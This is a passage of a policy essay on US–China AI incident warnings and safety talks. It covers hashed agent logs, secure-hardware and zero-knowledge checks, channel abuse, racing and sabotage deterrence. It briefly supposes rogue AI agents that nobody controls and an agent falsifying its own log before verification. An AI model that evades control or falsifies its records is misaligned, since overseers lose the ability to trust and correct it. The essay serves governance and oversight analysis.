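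A company that knows its report may reach Beijing has a further reason to say little. The government could ask for a short section that it may forward, containing the fields in the sample notice, and a confidential section that it will not send abroad. The Frontier Model Forum's NIST slides caution that sharing information should not accidentally trigger reporting duties. For instance, an engineer who answers a Chinese technician's question should not have to worry that the answer sets a legal deadline running.

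### Proving one fact while hiding the rest

The digital fingerprints in the sample notice rely on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Two governments comparing stolen credentials, as OpenAI and Hugging Face did, could exchange only the fingerprints, so neither would have to reveal a password the other didn't already have.

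Hashing hides only things that are hard to guess, such as long random passwords. It doesn't hide internet addresses of the older, more common type, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and an ordinary computer can hash every one in minutes.

If the sender later shows the agent's full log to the victim or an outside expert, the recipient can calculate the log's fingerprint and compare it with the original to confirm that nobody has altered the log since the first night. This check can't reveal whether somebody, or the agent itself, falsified the log before then, but a government that sends the fingerprint within an hour has much less time to invent a convincing story.

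Secure hardware could check the log without showing it to anyone. Both governments would first examine a small checking program. The developer would then load the log into a sealed part of a processor, and the program would search it for, say, any instruction that named the power company. The processor would release a signed "yes" or "no", much as the imaging device at Votkinsk measured a missile without revealing its design. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials suggesting that similar sealed environments can keep test data private during evaluations of AI models.

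Beijing would have to trust the processor, and American companies design most of the suitable ones. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into sealed processors, especially when they had physical access to the machine, as the developer would. Bucknall and colleagues say that hardware checks on the use of computing power are at an early stage and need protection against tampering.

A mathematical method called a zero-knowledge proof relies less on hardware. It lets one side prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the data. A developer could use it to show that a particular model produced a particular answer while keeping the weights secret. Such proofs take far more computing than the calculation itself, which makes them impractical for long records of a large model's work. They also can't show that the input data was genuine.

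Trusted investigators may be more useful than either method for now. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, published their conclusions without revealing everything they had seen. But OpenAI set the limits of their review, and they all worked for American organisations. For an incident involving China, the two governments would need to choose investigators in advance, perhaps from a neutral country, and give them a narrow question. Those investigators would be an attractive target for spies from both sides.

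No technical method can prove that nobody in a government ordered an attack, because the order might never appear in the company's records. At best, such a method can show that the company's part of the story is consistent.

### Could a rival misuse the channel?

A government that suspects a false warning can protect itself by comparing what each response costs with what it might save. A response is worth making if

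q × H > K

where q is the chance that the notice is genuine, H is the harm that the response would prevent if so, and K is the cost of the response. Suppose a real agent would do $200 million of damage. Searching the power company's records costs $100,000, so it is worthwhile even if only one notice in 2,000 is genuine. Disconnecting part of the grid costs $50 million, so the recipient should be at least 25 per cent confident first. The search will usually settle whether an intruder is there. Even a very suspicious government should therefore read the notices, and no notice should oblige it to do more than that.

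The formula leaves out the risk that a rival already inside the network will watch which systems the defenders examine during the search. The defenders can make this harder by copying the records and studying them on separate machines.

A government could also describe a real attack as an accident to delay retaliation, so the recipient shouldn't relax its defences in return for a notice. If the intrusion continues after the sender has said that the agent was stopped, the notice becomes evidence of bad faith.

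Collecting intelligence through the channel is a more likely form of abuse, since it requires no lies. A victim that asks about an address reveals that it has detected an intrusion, and a guilty government could then hide its remaining access. The victim may prefer to watch the intruder first and ask only after blocking it, though waiting is dangerous if the intruder is an agent that nobody controls. An official who answers a false warning with "we stopped that on Tuesday" also reveals to the sender how good the defences are, so the first reply should only confirm that the notice has arrived.

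Meetings pose a different risk, espionage against the participants, which Guest and Williams leave out of their analysis. It matters more for a standing dialogue than for a written form, because intelligence services would learn which engineers understand a country's AI systems and could approach them. A state would limit this exposure by sending the same few officials each time and bringing in company engineers only when an incident requires them.

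Elmgren and Koh mention an American worry that Beijing will demand concessions just for taking part. They think the best protection is for both governments to believe they need the channel about equally, and they see signs of this in China's emergency planning and Washington's alarm over Mythos. If one side comes to feel safer than the other, it could again treat answering the phone as a favour. In a voluntary channel, the only check on this is that a government that refused to answer would also miss warnings about agents in its own networks.

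## How far should the exchange between Washington and Beijing go?

Most American and Chinese specialists who have written about the AI talks want the two governments to be able to warn each other about accidents. They disagree about whether the governments should also accept limits on their own AI, and whether the United States should tighten its chip controls during the talks.

### From comparing notes to setting limits

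MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange in which technical experts from both governments meet regularly to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would adopt the precautions it found useful, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander think the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons worked this way. Biden and Xi negotiated the timing of the announcement, but each already wanted humans to keep control of the weapons.

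This kind of dialogue is hard to wreck because neither side has made a bargain it could break. But it gives neither government any influence over a rival that sees no need for a precaution.

Paul Triolo hopes for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, meaning acts that each government would treat as unacceptable. He lists AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and the use of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander, who quote him, think the next round of talks can't deliver this much. Red lines on hacking and theft would also be hard to apply, since both governments spy and a victim often can't tell who broke in. Asia Society, whose briefing draws on Triolo's work, expects an arrangement to emerge over at least one to two years in which testing bodies talk to each other and security officials and diplomats oversee them. The first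 confidence-building measures would cover cybersecurity and biological misuse.

Chris McGuire wants agreements that would "likely place some constraints on China's development of AI", along with "modest constraints" on American capabilities. But before the May summit, he predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. He recommended a narrow dialogue combined with "maximum pressure" through export controls, which he thinks would eventually change Beijing's calculations.

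The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the two governments discuss slowing AI development. They would set up an "AI red phone", agree on a definition of a threat serious enough to justify slowing the most advanced work, and form a working group on how each side uses testing and restrictions to control its pace. They would also declare research on controlling AI a public good.

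### Americans who would sign nothing

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* welcomes talks but opposes any formal agreement, because a binding deal hurts whichever side honours it if the other doesn't. The institute particularly fears that finance ministries will negotiate commitments that look good at a summit. This worry is realistic because the Treasury leads the American side.

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, describes a harder line that he doesn't share. Its supporters say that Beijing gains from long negotiations, which delay any change and let it look responsible while giving up very little. The two governments may also use the same words differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting Chinese technology from foreign threats. Kimmel accepts much of this, but concludes that negotiators should choose their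 subjects carefully rather than give up.

Others worry about what China would learn. RAND warns that sharing the equivalent of seat belts and brakes could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". American officials similarly feared that if they gave Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons, it might keep the weapons at higher readiness. This objection carries some weight against sharing safety methods, and so against the Center for American Progress's last proposal, but little against a short incident notice.

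### What Chinese scholars propose

Chinese scholars tend to begin with dangers that both countries face. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, considers misuse by criminals and terrorists the most promising subject for early cooperation. Xiao would start with emergency contact points between agencies and build a fuller crisis system later. Xiao also criticises Beijing for not publishing an agenda, leaving the United States to propose much of it.

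Xiao mainly faults Washington for asking to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat. Xiao argues that new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting make cooperation harder, and distrust has already spread to security research. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then barred its staff from using the model. Such a report could be a useful warning, but it's hard for the other side to see it as one during a trade dispute.

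Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a narrower exchange in a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* He would use a channel only to find out whether a dangerous event was real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. A message would give the time, the sector affected, signs of possible deception, the steps taken to contain the event and how confident the sender was about who caused it. This is close to what the American proposals recommend, except for the last item, which Elmgren and Koh would keep out of the channel.

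In the same collection, Sun Chenghao suggests that the two countries think of themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. But he doubts they can soon be open with each other about nuclear weapons and other strategic forces. The Tsinghua centre does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign ministry, so its scholars probably know what officials will tolerate. Some people close to the state are more suspicious. According to a column in Jewish World Review, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise.

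### Could a secret race defeat itself?

Some writers think secrecy itself is the main danger. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival. It would steal the results if it could, as the Soviet Union obtained atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project. If American security were good enough to prevent theft, China would have more reason to attack the data centres before the project finished.

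Hiding the whole project would avoid this, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that anything so large could stay secret. China might also hold off if it thought it could still win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Even a successful secret project would give a few people overwhelming power without the public scrutiny that democracy needs.

Katzke and Futerman describe the choice between racing and holding back as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do so. The table shows what one state gains in their example. (The paper prints the 0 and the 2 the other way round, which doesn't fit its own description of the game.)

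| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

If p is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), which equals 1 + p. Holding back is better once p passes one-ninth, about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

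The result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is set at 2. If it were 9, a state would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would not race in order to hold back itself. If it were 11, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. People who want to race believe that the United States could win safely, so they would set this value much higher.

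The main counterargument comes from Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, although they were defending their own proposal. They argue that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt without some way to detect and stop violations. Katzke and Futerman think that fear of the conflict a violation would cause may be enforcement enough, but governments that already expect the worst of each other would find it hard to rely on that fear. The assumption that one country could gain a decisive advantage is also uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja mention critics who doubt it because the two countries seem to be only months apart. If those critics are right, both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's case against it are weaker.

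### Deterrence by visibility

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also think secrecy is dangerous, but they rely on threats rather than restraint. They predict that states will sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the world through AI, and that the prospect of sabotage will deter them all. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Deterrence works only if each state can see its rivals' projects and damage them. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to explain what would provoke sabotage, develop ways to inspect data centres, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Their clearest red line is a large fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without human researchers.

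In the main reply, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. Spies might also miss a breakthrough because it came too quickly or happened in one of many scattered laboratories. Spying to monitor a rival's progress also looks much like an attempt to steal its work.

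A calculation with invented numbers shows how dangerous false alarms could be. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that spies would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it were and 10 per cent of the time if it were not. Only about a third of alarms would then be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not close. If inspections or convincing explanations cut the false-alarm rate to 2 per cent, about 70 per cent of alarms would be correct, but the other 30 per cent would still lead to mistaken attacks.

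Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, and that their proposals would reduce the problem. This is a good answer if states would sabotage each other anyway, but if not, the doctrine could encourage attacks that nobody had planned. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat deters only leaders who already believe in it, and there may always be one who hasn't heard of it.

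The proposal also conflicts with the need to protect model weights. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a project would need security strong enough to keep its models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage it. It isn't clear that such a level of security exists, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence could penetrate would probably be vulnerable to other skilled thieves too.

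### Does a lead buy safety?

According to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, McGuire has argued for controls that "expand the U.S. lead in AI as much as possible". Bostrom's example of a developer with a year's lead shows how such a lead could give developers time to work on safety. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos and let defenders use it first is probably the best recent example of a company using a lead this way.

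But a national lead doesn't give an American company time to be careful if another American company is close behind. OpenAI was near the front and still missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. The size of the American lead is also uncertain. Trump put it at one to two years, but Xiao describes Silicon Valley's shock at how close Moonshot's Kimi K3 came to the best American models.

The most useful evidence would be records of how companies use the time a lead gives them. If developers tested for longer and delayed more releases when their rivals were further behind, a sceptic should accept that a lead improves safety to some degree. If the size of their lead made no difference to how quickly they released models, the case for a larger lead would have to rest on military or economic advantage.

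### Can the talks be kept apart from chip controls?

McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the safety talks should not cover export controls. But he also wants the controls to put pressure on Beijing, and it will be hard to persuade Chinese officials that the talks and the controls are separate. The Geneva talks soon turned to export controls, although the new rule on rented chips did not stop the Shenzhen meeting.

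It is also uncertain whether pressure would make China more willing to accept limits. Kimmel thinks China is racing for nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate controls while it is behind, and he sees this as the closer parallel to AI. If he is right, a wider American lead could make Beijing less willing to sign the agreements McGuire wants. Beijing might still respond to a warning about its own power grid, since doing so would not require it to accept being behind.

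A Chinese agreement to limit its AI soon after the United States tightened its controls would support McGuire, particularly if Chinese officials gave the controls as a reason. The tariff truce that expires in January 2027 could provide an earlier test of MacCarthy and Schonander's view that AI and trade can be kept separate. That view would be hard to maintain if Beijing stopped answering AI messages because of a trade dispute, but there would be good evidence for it if duty officers kept exchanging messages throughout.

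### Do small exchanges build trust?

Godek and Elmgren argue that American and Chinese officials can sustain a dialogue if they meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and each see some value in it. Unofficial talks have lasted, with Tsinghua's centre and Brookings holding 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019 and producing three reports on terminology. Official contacts have been more fragile. The Geneva channel did not survive the change of American president, mainly, according to Asia Society, because general diplomats and security officials staffed it rather than institutions with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models.

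Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six participants in unofficial talks to rate 12 possible subjects for a government dialogue. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials thought progress was more likely than not on only two subjects, nuclear risk and the use of new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly everything. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and referrals, and 13 people are too few to show which group is right. The former officials have seen more talks fail, and people who doubt that talks help are less likely to join unofficial ones.

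An exchange can also be useful without building trust. The R Street Institute points out that the Cold War hotline was valuable because it let enemies communicate in a crisis, not because it produced treaties.

Each government could test whether the exchange was real by counting the incidents its rival reported before the victim noticed them. Suppose ten stray AI agents crossed the border in a year. A government that reported eight of them first would have accepted some embarrassment to help its rival. If it reported only the two that were already in the news, its rival would have learned almost nothing from the exchange, even if the meetings were friendly.
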